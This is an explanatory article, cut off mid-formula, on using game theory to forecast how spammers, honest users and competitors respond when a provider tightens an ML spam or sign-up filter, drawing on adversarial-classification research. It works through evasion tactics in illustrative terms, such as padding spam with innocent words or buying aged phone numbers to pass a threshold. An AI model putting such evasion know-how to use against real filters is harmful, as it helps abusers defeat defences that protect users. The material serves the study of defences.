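# Predicting how attackers, users and competitors respond to a change in a machine-learning defence

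## The problem and the game theory it needs

Companies use machine learning to filter spam, block payments with stolen cards and refuse dangerous requests to chatbots. When a company changes one of these defences, it also changes other people's incentives. Attackers may adapt or go elsewhere, honest customers may change their habits or close their accounts, and competitors may have to deal with the attackers and customers who leave. The study of these reactions draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and on two decades of research into machine learning under attack.

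Suppose an e-mail provider makes its spam filter stricter. Before release, its engineers run the new filter over last month's mail. It catches more spam and blocks hardly any more legitimate messages, so they expect cleaner inboxes next month. But last month's spammers wrote their messages to get past the old filter, and next month they will write for the new one. Some legitimate senders, such as a shop with a weekly newsletter, will find their mail blocked and will reword it or give up on the provider. Other providers will also see their traffic change. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) points out that spammers commonly send one generic template to many organisations, though it offers this as a reason for its model and does not measure it. A template rewritten to pass one filter will therefore turn up at the others too. A spammer may also drop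 the provider's customers from the mailing list and concentrate on another provider's, which security researchers call displacement.

### What a filter does, and how attackers get past it

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here spam and legitimate mail. Engineers give a learning algorithm training data, a set of past messages labelled with the correct class, and the algorithm learns which features go with which class. Naive Bayes, the standard method for spam in the early 2000s, compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and takes the logarithm of the ratio. It scores a new message essentially by adding up the logarithms for its words. Messages that score above a threshold go to the spam folder.

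Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. It then catches more spam and also produces more false positives, legitimate messages that it wrongly blocks. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave their filter 1 point for every correct decision, −1 for letting a spam message through, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. With the smallest of those penalties, the filter should block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed

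(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1.

The numerator is what the filter loses by blocking a legitimate message instead of delivering it, and the denominator is what it gains by blocking a spam message. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds that a message is spam must exceed 500.5 to 1 before the filter blocks it, which makes the filter far more lenient.

Dalvi and colleagues tested these filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. On the unmodified mail, the lenient filter missed 165 spam messages and had one false positive, while the strict filter missed 94 and had two. These results favour switching to the strict filter. But when the researchers simulated a spammer who could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, both filters missed all 481 spam messages, and their false positives did not change. The strict filter had lost its 71 extra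 catches but still produced one more false positive than the lenient one.

Total failure is a pessimistic result, because this simulated spammer knew the filter's parameters exactly. Still, a spammer who could only swap words for synonyms got 408 of the 481 messages past the strict filter. Dalvi and colleagues also designed a filter to account for the added words, and it missed only 93 messages with no false positives. But they gave it an exact model of the spammer's behaviour, which was also an unfair advantage.

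In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik distinguishes evasion from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. A spammer who opens thousands of accounts and marks his own messages as "not spam" is poisoning the filter if the provider retrains it on those reports. Dalvi and colleagues assumed clean training data, so their results apply only to evasion.

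Real mail may change less abruptly than it did in their simulation. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, trained filters on the oldest 4,000 messages in each of four collections and tested them on later mail. In the three collections that covered several years, filters designed for senders who adapt generally beat ordinary ones. In the fourth, which covered only a few months of 2007, most methods did about equally well. A filter's score on last month's mail may therefore hold up for a while if nothing else happens. But the senders in those collections had never faced the filters being tested, so the experiment could measure only the general drift of spam over time, not a reaction to any particular filter. This difference affects the choice of remedy because, as Dalvi and colleagues note, learning methods that track drift allow for data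 that changes with time but not for changes that the classifier itself provokes.

### Players, payoffs and the order of moves

A game in the mathematical sense has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Its definition also includes the information each player has when choosing an action.

Suppose the provider chooses between a lenient filter and a strict one, and a single spammer either rewrites and sends a batch of messages or leaves this provider's customers alone. The figures are illustrative, in thousands of dollars a month. Rewriting and sending the messages costs the spammer 5. The spam that gets through earns the spammer 6 under the lenient filter and 4 under the strict one, and costs the provider the same amount. The strict filter also costs the provider 3 in false positives, whether or not any spam arrives. Each cell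 below gives the provider's payoff first, then the spammer's.

| | Spammer rewrites and sends | Spammer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient filter** | −6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Strict filter** | −7, −1 | −3, 0 |

In the first case, both sides choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. A player's best response is the action that serves that player best, given what the others do. If the spammer sends, the provider loses 6 with the lenient filter and 7 with the strict one. If the spammer stays away, the provider loses nothing with the lenient filter and 3 with the strict one. The lenient filter is therefore the provider's best response either way, and the spammer's best response to it is to send, for a profit of 1. This puts them in the top left cell, where the provider loses 6. The cell is a Nash equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing only its own choice.

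Suppose instead that the provider moves first, installing a filter that the spammer can observe before deciding whether to send. This is a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it for competing firms in 1934. We solve it backwards, starting with the player who moves last. If the filter is lenient, the spammer sends and the provider loses 6. If the filter is strict, the spammer would lose 1 by sending, so he stays away and the provider loses only the 3 from false positives. The provider should therefore choose the strict filter, which is the opposite of the earlier advice even though the payoffs are the same.

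This works only if the provider sticks to its choice. Once the spammer has gone, the provider would save 3 by relaxing the filter again, and a spammer who expects that will wait.

Going first also gives no advantage if it leaves the other side's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the spammer's costs fall from 5 to 3. Sending now earns 3 against the lenient filter and 1 against the strict one, so the spammer sends either way. The provider then does best by choosing the lenient filter, whoever moves first, and loses 6.

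Some games have no stable cell. If the spammer's costs go back to 5 and the cost of false positives falls from 3 to 1, the bottom row of the table becomes −5, −1 and −1, 0. The provider now prefers the strict filter if the spammer sends and the lenient one if not, while the spammer wants to send only against the lenient filter, so in every cell one of them would gain by switching. The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which means that each side randomises. The provider is strict half the time, the spammer sends half the time, and neither can gain by changing its odds. With many spammers, this can be read as half of them sending. The provider loses 3 on average in this equilibrium, but would lose only 1 if it openly committed to the strict filter.

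Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they simulated a spammer and a filter taking turns over many rounds. The spammer padded messages with innocent words. Retraining on that mail made the filter treat those words as suspicious, so the spammer switched to others. After the next round of retraining, the filter treated the abandoned words as innocent again. The two never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values.

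Whether to use the Nash or the Stackelberg solution depends largely on what the attacker can find out. Brückner and Scheffer list the conditions under which a defender can safely play a Nash equilibrium: the attacker must be rational and play it too, there must be only one equilibrium, and the attacker must know nothing about the filter before acting. The last condition is doubtful for a spam filter, since a spammer can open an account with the provider, send it test messages and see which ones reach the inbox. Brückner and Scheffer therefore treat the filter as the first mover and the sender as the second. This doesn't require a single equilibrium, but it still assumes that the sender responds in his own best interest.

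### Whom a two-player model leaves out

Much of the early work on attacks against classifiers assumed a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The game in the spam table is not zero-sum, because the strict filter's false positives reduce the provider's payoff by 3 without benefiting the spammer. Assuming a zero-sum game would also remove the effect the example is meant to show, because in a two-player zero-sum game where both sides may randomise, the defender does just as well moving at the same time as the attacker as moving first.

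Assuming a zero-sum game also leads to worse filters, at least in Brückner and Scheffer's tests. They compared a zero-sum version of their filter with one that assumed the sender only wants his mail delivered. Across all test periods, the zero-sum version did significantly better than an ordinary classifier (a support vector machine) 50 times and significantly worse 8 times. Against the version that assumed a less hostile sender, it won 9 times and lost 48.

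Vorobeychik doubts that this kind of objection matters much, arguing that an attacker who maximises the model's errors has proved a useful stand-in for real attackers, and that the usual way of hardening a model (training it on attacked inputs) works whatever process generates the attacks. This is a reasonable defence of using zero-sum models to build classifiers. It helps less with forecasting, because whether a spammer rewrites his messages or leaves depends on his profits, which a model that only counts errors does not include.

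The zero-sum assumption is wrong for ordinary users, the people and firms who use a system for its intended purpose. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a good student getting into a good college, which benefits both. Likewise, a legitimate sender and an e-mail provider both want the message to arrive. Brückner and Scheffer include legitimate senders, but they merge all senders, honest and abusive, into a single player. When they set a low penalty for changing messages, this player altered about 32 words in the average spam message and 3 in the average legitimate one, which is a sensible pattern. But the player can only alter messages, so the model can't represent a newsletter moving to another provider.

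Competitors are missing for much the same reason. Arce (2026) observes in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* that games about detecting intruders typically have one attacker and one defender, and rarely explain why the defender is in business. The spam table has the same weakness. It sets the provider's loss from false positives at a fixed 3, but the real loss depends on how many customers leave, which depends on whether a rival offers them a better filter.

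Researchers have gradually added more kinds of player to these models. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, who knew of no earlier systematic treatment, modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary with separate costs and gains. In their spam experiments a missed message lost the filter 1 point and earned the spammer 20, so the game was not zero-sum, although Hardt and colleagues later described it that way. In Brückner and Scheffer's prediction games of 2011, the filter moves first and the sender responds. In 2015 Hardt and colleagues replaced the attacker with ordinary people who change their own features, at some cost, to get a better decision, and called the problem strategic classification. In 2018 Tong and colleagues had several defenders choose their models at once, before one attacker picked a single attack to use on all of them. Models that bring users, attackers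 and rival firms together are more recent. In Arce's model, two platforms choose how hard to defend themselves, users choose a platform and hackers choose a target. Better security draws in users, and a larger user base lets hackers work at greater scale, so a stronger defence can attract attacks as well as deter them. In *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (2026), De Cornière and Taylor also treat larger firms as more valuable targets, and find that the effect of security on competition depends on how the firms make their money. Both sets of results come from theory, not from records of actual attacks.

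## Describing the change and those who will react to it

Before predicting any reaction, an analyst has to write down what will change and who could respond to it, because a model can only predict reactions that someone has included in it. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, advise doing this in ordinary language before choosing a type of game. The analyst finds out who has a stake in the decision, what each of them could do, and how their results depend on one another.

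### Listing the actors

Suppose the e-mail provider also screens new accounts, because spammers open them in bulk to send mail from. A classifier scores every sign-up for likely abuse, and the provider refuses those above a threshold. It now wants "a stricter account filter", which is too vague a description to predict reactions from. A usable description might be that, from 1 March, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7 for sign-ups on the website but not in the phone app, refused applicants no longer learn the reason, and the provider makes no announcement. The provider can then see that spammers can switch to the app, an honest applicant who gets no reason can't correct the mistake, and a competitor may not notice the change for months.

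The analyst then fills in a row for everyone who could notice the change or its side effects.

| Actor | Options | Can observe | Gains | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (defender) | Keep the old threshold; lower it | Spam reports, refusals, appeals | Fewer spam accounts | Lost customers, staff for appeals |
| Spammer (attacker) | Carry on; disguise sign-ups; buy existing accounts; go to another provider; stop | Which of his test sign-ups succeed | Income from delivered spam | Phone numbers, labour, lost accounts |
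| Small shop (ordinary user) | Apply as before; send extra proof of identity; go to another provider; give up | Whether its own application succeeds | A working business address | Time, personal data |
| Other provider (competitor) | Do nothing; tighten its own filter; advertise easy sign-up; stop offering free accounts | Its own sign-ups and spam reports | New customers | More spam, or a new filter |

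The list of options for every actor needs to include doing nothing and leaving. The spammer's list should also include ways to get around the classifier without fooling it, such as buying accounts that someone else has already opened.

Payoffs are usually the hardest part to fill in, and Vonk and colleagues point out that every type of game needs them. If the actors move in sequence, the analyst also needs to establish what each one knows at each decision and how likely any chance events are. Actors may differ in ways the others can't see. For example, one spammer may own a stock of phone numbers while another has to buy them. The model then needs a probability for each kind of spammer.

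It helps to ask what each actor could earn elsewhere. In the previous section's spam table, the spammer's payoff for staying away is 0, which assumes he has no other target.

### From the list to a diagram

An influence diagram turns such a list into a graph with three kinds of node. A chance node, drawn as a circle, stands for something that no actor in the model chooses, such as whether a particular sign-up gets through. A decision node, drawn as a square, stands for an actor's choice, and a utility node, drawn as a diamond, holds an actor's payoff. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows influence. An arrow into a square shows that the actor knows the value at the other end of the arrow when choosing. If there is no such arrow, the actor has to choose without knowing that value.

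The original influence diagrams had only one decision-maker, so everyone else's behaviour appeared as a chance node. Vonk and colleagues illustrate this with a state that tries to deter an attack. The single-actor diagram treats the attack as a chance event with a given probability, while a multi-agent influence diagram, a form that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed, gives the attacker a decision node and payoffs of his own. An e-mail provider that models the spammer as a chance node assumes that he will keep behaving as he did before.

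The diagram for the account filter has four squares (the provider's threshold and the choices of the spammer, the shop and the competitor) and a diamond for each actor's payoff. It also has circles and arrows, which are described below.

- **The spammer.** An arrow runs from the threshold to a circle for the results of his test sign-ups, and another from there to his choice. No arrow runs directly from the threshold to his choice, because he can't look it up. The threshold and his choice together determine how many spam accounts survive, which affects both his payoff and the provider's.
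- **The shop.** The threshold influences whether its application succeeds, and the shop sees the result before deciding what to do. Its decision affects its own payoff and the provider's.
- **The competitor.** The choices of the spammer and the shop both feed into a circle for the competitor's new sign-ups, which the competitor sees before choosing. Its choice affects its own payoff and also what the spammer and the shop get if they have moved there.

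The arrows must not form a loop, so if the analyst wants the spammer to respond to the competitor in turn, the diagram needs a second set of nodes for the following month.

Each actor follows a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action for everything the actor might observe. The spammer's rule might be to stay if at least half of his test accounts survive and otherwise to leave. Once every actor has a rule, the probability of any complete course of events is a product with one term for each node:

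Pr(all nodes) = product of Pr(node | the nodes with arrows into it)

The terms for the squares come from the decision rules, and the other terms from the analyst's estimates. The analyst can use the product of these terms to calculate each actor's expected payoff, and then check whether a set of rules is a Nash equilibrium.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also requires the arrows to stand for cause and effect, and calls the result a causal game. Without this requirement, the diagram can describe what tends to occur together but can't predict what happens when somebody intervenes. In one equilibrium of the deterrence example, the state issues explicit warnings only when it is strong, and its adversary, who can see its strength, attacks only when the state is weak. When the state issues an explicit warning, its expected payoff is 1. But if its allies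 force it to issue one every time, it will be weak and suffer an attack half the time, and its expected payoff falls to 0. Similarly, companies with strict account filters may see little abuse because they also employ large fraud teams, so a company that copies only the filter shouldn't expect the same result.

### Whether the actors know of the change

An analyst can use a causal game to predict the effects of a new filter in two cases. In the first, the filter takes effect after everybody has settled on their decision rules, and they keep following those rules. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention, and the analyst solves the original game before altering it to include the filter. In the second, a pre-policy intervention, the actors know about the filter when they choose their rules, so the analyst alters the game first and then solves it.

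The spam table shows how much the provider's loss depends on the spammer's response. If the provider replaces the lenient filter with the strict one and the spammer carries on as before, the provider's loss rises from 6 to 7, so the change looks like a mistake. If the spammer finds out and stays away, the loss falls to 3.

A provider can answer the post-policy question by running a new filter over last month's mail, because the spammers who wrote that mail can no longer change it. But to decide whether to release the filter, the provider needs the answer to the pre-policy question. Testing on old mail would make the strict filter here look worse than it is, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' strict filter looked better on old mail than it did once the simulated spammer had adapted.

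Hammond and colleagues' example is a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away, but it can only see who has a degree. In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone without a degree and would reject anyone with one. The firm loses nothing by having the rule against graduates, since none apply.

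Now suppose somebody sends every worker to university. If the firm doesn't know and keeps its rule, it rejects them all, and the average worker gets −1.5. If the firm knows before it sets its rule, it can work out that it no longer learns anything about a worker from a degree. With these payoffs, it does better by hiring everyone than by hiring no one, so the average worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

The distinction concerns what people know when they choose, whatever the dates. A filter due next month can change a spammer's plans today if he has heard about it. In practice, though, some actors will know about a change while others don't. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the framework to these cases. They prove that any change to a causal game breaks down into four basic operations, which in the account-filter example might look like this:

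- fixing a variable, or what determines it: the provider refuses every sign-up from one network, whatever its score;
- fixing the rule or the probabilities behind a variable: the provider commits itself to a threshold, or charges for each account and so changes the spammer's payoffs;
- adding a variable, such as the result of an identity check;
- removing a variable, such as the reason that refused applicants receive.

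Each operation may be visible to all, some or none of the actors. The analyst lets those who can't see a change choose their rules first, holds those rules fixed, applies the change, and then lets the others choose. A spammer who tests sign-ups every day may discover the unannounced threshold within a week. The shop may find out only if the provider refuses it, and the competitor may never find out. The analyst may therefore need separate forecasts for the first week and the sixth month.

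Telling only some people about a change can make the overall result worse, even if the change itself could only improve it. In Mishra and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Both therefore defect and serve four years in total. Suppose the authorities now offer to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. Cooperation becomes a reasonable choice for her, while Bob still defects. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the expected total rises to 4.5 years.

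Hiding information from someone is also an intervention, because it removes an arrow into their decision. If the firm in the job market can't see degrees, its best hiring rule no longer depends on who goes to university. Hiding the account filter's behaviour from the spammer would achieve less. The threshold would still determine how many of his accounts survive, so his best choice would still depend on it, but he would have to guess its value.

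### Why an attacker breaks the usual rule

The standard method for predicting the effect of an intervention, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replaces the probabilities for the variable that changes and copies all the others from existing data. Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation*, accept that this method often works in medicine and public health. It fails when an adversary learns of the intervention and acts to counter it, because some of the copied probabilities describe the adversary's own choices.

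Their example is a hostile agent who tries to enter a country through one of three ports. He picks port 1 with probability q₁, and the border police catch him there with probability p₁. The country can introduce checks at port 1 that are certain to catch him, and for simplicity these cost nothing. If he doesn't know about them, the chance of catching him rises by

q₁(1 − p₁),

which is never negative. But suppose that he arrives at port 1 and discovers the checks with probability k. He then switches to port 2 with probability s₂ or to port 3 with probability s₃, and otherwise gives up. The chance of catching him changes by

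q₁[k(s₂p₂ + s₃p₃) + (1 − k) − p₁].

For example, suppose that q₁ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1, and that he always switches to port 2. The standard rule predicts a gain of 20 percentage points. If he is certain to discover the checks, the country loses 25 points instead. The checks are worse than doing nothing whenever k exceeds about 0.44.

This result depends on assumptions about the attacker and the defender. The agent had been using a port where the police caught him 60% of the time, although he could have used one where they caught him 10% of the time. An attacker who already knew the odds and cared only about getting through would have chosen the safer port, and closing his best route could only have sent him to a worse one. The example also counts only captures as successes, so the country gains nothing when the agent gives up, whereas an e-mail provider would usually be glad if a spammer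 gave up. The checklist covers these assumptions in its entries on what the attacker knew beforehand and what the defender wants.

Ramiah and colleagues therefore add three things to the diagram: whether and when the adversary discovers the change, what he wants, and what he can do. The defender will rarely know these for certain, so Ramiah and colleagues use adversarial risk analysis to assign them probabilities. *A Causal Analysis of the Plots of Intelligent Adversaries* (2025) applies the same combination of diagram and risk analysis to attacks that need several stages of preparation. The forecast still fails if the adversary has an option that the defender never listed, such as a fourth port.

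### Whom to leave out

A diagram with every possible actor would be unmanageable. Hammond and colleagues offer a way to test which parts of a game affect which decisions. They add a node for each actor's decision rule and one for the parameters of each chance and utility node, then ask whether changing any of these could change a given actor's best response. In the job market example, a worker who knows the firm's hiring rule doesn't also need to know the firm's payoffs. The analyst can see this from the arrows before assigning any numbers.

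Applied to whole actors, this suggests leaving out anyone whose choices affect neither the provider's payoff nor the best responses of others who affect that payoff. An advertiser with a fixed annual contract might be one example. But even a weak effect counts as an arrow, and in a real market almost everyone has some effect on everyone else. When it is unclear whether to include an actor, a rougher test is to assume their most extreme plausible reaction and see whether the provider's decision changes.

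In the spam table, the strict filter costs the provider 3 and the lenient one costs 6. A competitor who attracts the blocked customers could raise the strict filter's cost, but the provider's decision would change only if that cost rose above 6. If such a rise is implausible, the model can leave out the competitor's effect on customers.

The competitor's effect on the spammer may still matter. Suppose the competitor relaxes its own filter, the spammer can earn 2 there, and he has the resources to attack only one provider. He would have earned 1 from the original provider under the lenient filter, so he now leaves regardless of which filter that provider chooses. The provider then loses nothing with the lenient filter and needlessly loses 3 with the strict one.

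These methods have had little practical use so far. Vonk and colleagues say that applications of causal game theory remain limited, and Mishra and colleagues leave testing on larger, empirical examples to future work. For now, a diagram mainly helps make assumptions explicit enough for colleagues to challenge.

### How realistic are the attackers in research?

An analyst who fills in the attacker's row from the research literature may describe the wrong attacker. In much of that literature, the attacker can alter an input by up to a small fixed amount and succeeds if the model then misjudges it. Researchers also classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the algorithm and its defences and has a copy of the training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. A spammer testing sign-ups is much closer to the black-box case. Neither description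 establishes what the attacker wants, what an attack costs him or what else he could do.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most real applications have no immediate need for models hardened against adversarial attacks, either because an attack is unlikely or because a measure outside the model works better. They note that two surveys, one of poisoning attacks and one on recommender systems, documented no real-life attacks. Ordinary Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist tweets in 2016 without any specialised attack algorithm. Raff and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only 6 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

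This argument draws on the literature and the authors' experience, and doesn't measure how often attacks occur. The 2020 study is evidence about defenders' priorities, not about attackers. Academic surveys may also miss attacks that companies never disclose. Still, the argument is a good reason to start the attacker's row with what people have done to the company and its peers, and to include a white-box attacker only if somebody could plausibly obtain the model.

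Raff and colleagues also give a break-even formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that a missed attack costs the same as any other error. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is then worth having only if

z < A × p.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a defence can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This limit assumes that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If it does 100 times as much, the limit rises to about 48 points. The formula also treats p, the share of inputs that are attacks, as fixed, although it depends on what attackers decide to do. A filter that drives spammers away will lower p, and a competitor's stricter filter may raise it again.

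## Predicting an attacker who can see the defence

Whether a new filter reduces attacks depends on how it affects each attacker's profit. An attacker usually has to change an input to get it past a filter, and every change takes money or time, or makes the input less useful to him. A rational attacker looks for the change that works with the smallest total loss, and makes it if a successful attack is worth more to him than that loss. Otherwise he gives up or finds another way in.

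### A filter with one feature

Suppose the e-mail provider's account filter looks only at the age of the applicant's phone number. A new number scores 1.0 for likely abuse, and the score falls by 0.1 for every month of age. The provider refuses any sign-up that scores above its threshold, currently 0.9. A spammer can buy older numbers for an extra $1 per month of age, and each account that gets through earns him $2.50. (These figures are illustrative too.)

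| Threshold | Age he needs | Extra cost | Profit per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 month | $1 | $1.50 |
| 0.8 | 2 months | $2 | $0.50 |
| 0.7 | 3 months | $3 | None, so he stops |

At the current threshold he buys one-month-old numbers, so all his sign-ups score exactly 0.9. If the provider tests thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7 on last month's sign-ups, both refuse every one of his. But if the provider releases the 0.8 threshold, he switches to two-month-old numbers, and all his sign-ups get through again at an extra $1 per account. If it releases the 0.7 threshold, he would lose money, so he stops trying.

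The sharp threshold gives the attacker an all-or-nothing choice. When the threshold is 0.7, a two-month-old number is no more use to him than a new one, so he compares the total cost of reaching 0.7 with the total gain. In other systems the reward rises gradually as the score falls, for example because the provider delays fewer of his messages. He then keeps making changes until the next one would cost more than it earns.

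### Adversarial classification

Real filters use thousands of features, so the attacker also has to decide which ones to change. Dalvi and colleagues worked this out for naive Bayes filters. Let the gap be the amount by which the total score of a spam message's words exceeds the filter's threshold. Each possible change, such as adding a particular word, has a cost and lowers the score by a known amount. The spammer's problem is to

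minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap.

The spammer sends the altered message if this minimum cost is less than his gain from getting it through, and otherwise leaves the message unchanged. Finding the exact minimum can take impractically long when there are many features, because it is a version of the knapsack problem (choosing items with the best total value for a limited weight). Dalvi and colleagues therefore round the scores to small steps and build up a solution one feature at a time. If every change costs the same, the spammer can start with the change that lowers the score most.

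They also prove a shortcut for identifying messages that the spammer won't disguise. Let r be the largest reduction in score he can get per unit of cost, and G his gain from a delivered message. If a message scores more than r × G above the threshold, disguising it would cost him more than he gains, so he leaves it unchanged. For example, if each added word costs 1, a delivered message earns 20 and the best word lowers the score by 0.3, he won't disguise a message that scores more than 6 above the threshold.

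The provider can use the same calculation in reverse. For any message x′ that arrives, the redesigned filter works out

Pr(x′ | spam) = sum of Pr(x | spam) over every original spam message x that the spammer would turn into x′.

The redesigned filter of Dalvi and colleagues rates a message as more likely to be spam if it has just enough innocent words to pass as legitimate. It also clears some legitimate mail. If a message looks slightly like spam but would have been easy to disguise, it is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it. Dalvi and colleagues give this as the reason their filter had fewer false positives than the ordinary one.

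The improvement depended on what the spammer could change. When his changes were measured in characters and he could add up to 200, the results were much the same as when he added whole words. The ordinary strict filter missed 477 of the 481 spam messages, and the redesigned one missed 94. When he swapped words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the redesigned one missed 164, with one false positive. In a second collection, where more than half the messages were spam, the penalties for the ordinary filter's mistakes outweighed the credit for its correct decisions.

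However, the spammer in these tests was still disguising his mail for the ordinary filter, because Dalvi and colleagues assume he doesn't know the provider has redesigned it. Their figures therefore predict how the redesigned filter would perform from its release until the spammer finds out about it.

### The Stackelberg prediction game

To predict what happens after that day, the provider has to work out the spammer's reply to every filter it might choose. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, write this as one optimisation inside another. The defender chooses a defence a to maximise

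U_D(a, b\*(a)), where b\*(a) is the attack b that maximises U_A(a, b).

U_D is the defender's payoff and U_A is the attacker's. The inner problem gives the attacker's best response to each defence, and the outer problem gives the defence with the highest U_D after that response.

In Brückner and Scheffer's version, the defence is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and a message's score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, written w·x. The attack is a change from x to x′. The simplest sender they consider wants a low score, and his cost of changing a message rises with the square of the distance he moves it. If ρ measures how expensive changes are, he minimises

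w·x′ + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives his best response:

x′ = x − w/ρ.

The attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, which lowers the score by ‖w‖²/ρ. If the provider doubles all its weights, the original score doubles but the reduction quadruples.

Suppose the only feature is the share of a message that is sales text, and ρ = 4. The spammer's message is all sales text, so x = 1. The provider wants this message to score as high as possible and blocks anything that scores above 0.8.

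| Weight | Score before the spammer responds | Score after he responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

Only a weight near 2 blocks the message. With a smaller weight, the score is too low even before the spammer edits the message, and a larger one gives him a reason to remove more of the sales text. A provider that ignored this response would choose the largest weight it could.

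### When both sides choose at once

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had earlier studied the same kind of contest with simultaneous moves. In that version, the provider takes the spammer's mail as given when it chooses its weights. In the example, more weight raises the message's score as long as any sales text remains, so the provider keeps raising the weight and the spammer keeps cutting sales text. The only equilibrium is at a weight of 4, where the message contains no sales text, scores 0 and gets through. If the provider moves first, it can stop at a weight of 2 and block the message, but it then has to avoid raising the weight when half-disguised messages arrive.

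A real filter would differ less between the two versions, because Brückner and Scheffer's provider also has to classify legitimate mail correctly and is penalised for extreme weights. The simultaneous version needs further conditions to give a single prediction. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) sets these out, and one is that a higher score always hurts one side and helps the other.

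In some models, the attacker moves first instead, and the defender adjusts the classifier after seeing the attack. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi) describes several. This order of moves could suit a company that retrains its filter every day against attackers who adapt slowly. Brückner and Scheffer object that it requires the attacker to reveal changes before the defender has committed to a classifier.

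In their 2011 tests, they used real mail to compare both versions with ordinary training. They trained each filter on 400 messages and tested it on 20 batches of later mail from each of the four collections, which gives 80 comparisons. The score combined the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam. The table shows the number of statistically significant differences.

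| | Better than a support vector machine | Worse | Better than logistic regression | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous (Nash) filter | 72 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Best Stackelberg filter | 69 | 6 | 57 | 5 |

Logistic regression, like the support vector machine, is a standard method that ignores the sender's response. Both game-based filters clearly beat the ordinary ones. They were nearly even against each other, with 16 wins for the Stackelberg filter and 14 for the Nash filter. The order of moves may still matter, because these senders had never faced either filter. The game-based filters' advantage over the ordinary ones shrank as the training data grew from 50 messages to 3,200, so a provider with millions of messages might gain much less.

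*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer, 2012) reports that a defence based on a game model coped with entirely new cyber attacks and needed much less retraining than standard defences. This supports using such models to build defences, but it is weaker evidence that they predict what attackers will do, because a classifier can improve even if the attacker model behind it is wrong.

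### A case that computers can solve quickly

An optimisation problem that contains another is usually hard to solve. Brückner and Scheffer's method finds a set of weights that no small adjustment can improve, but a very different set might be better. Researchers have found how to avoid this problem for one family of games, in which both sides measure their losses by squared differences.

In these games the model predicts a number, such as a fraud score, and the attacker wants it to predict a different number, z. He chooses x′ to minimise

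(w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖²,

where γ sets the cost of changing the input. If α = ‖w‖²/γ, the prediction after his best response is

(w·x + αz) / (1 + α).

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the one the attacker wants. For example, if the original fraud score is 1 and he wants 0, he gets it down to 0.8 when α is 0.25 and to 0.2 when α is 4. Because this formula gives his reply to any set of model weights, the defender can substitute it into the outer problem and solve a single optimisation.

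*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a faster alternative to a method that Bishop and colleagues published in 2020. The older method approximates the lowest achievable error by repeatedly halving an interval. Each step solves a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices, and the test problems took about 30 steps. Wang and colleagues proved that solving a single semidefinite program is enough, then reduced that program to a simpler kind of problem. In their experiments, the final method was up to 20,000 times faster than the older one.

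A change of variables published in 2022 made the problem simpler still. It rescales the weights and α into a single list of numbers r, and the defender then solves

minimise ‖Lr − b‖², subject to ‖r‖ = 1,

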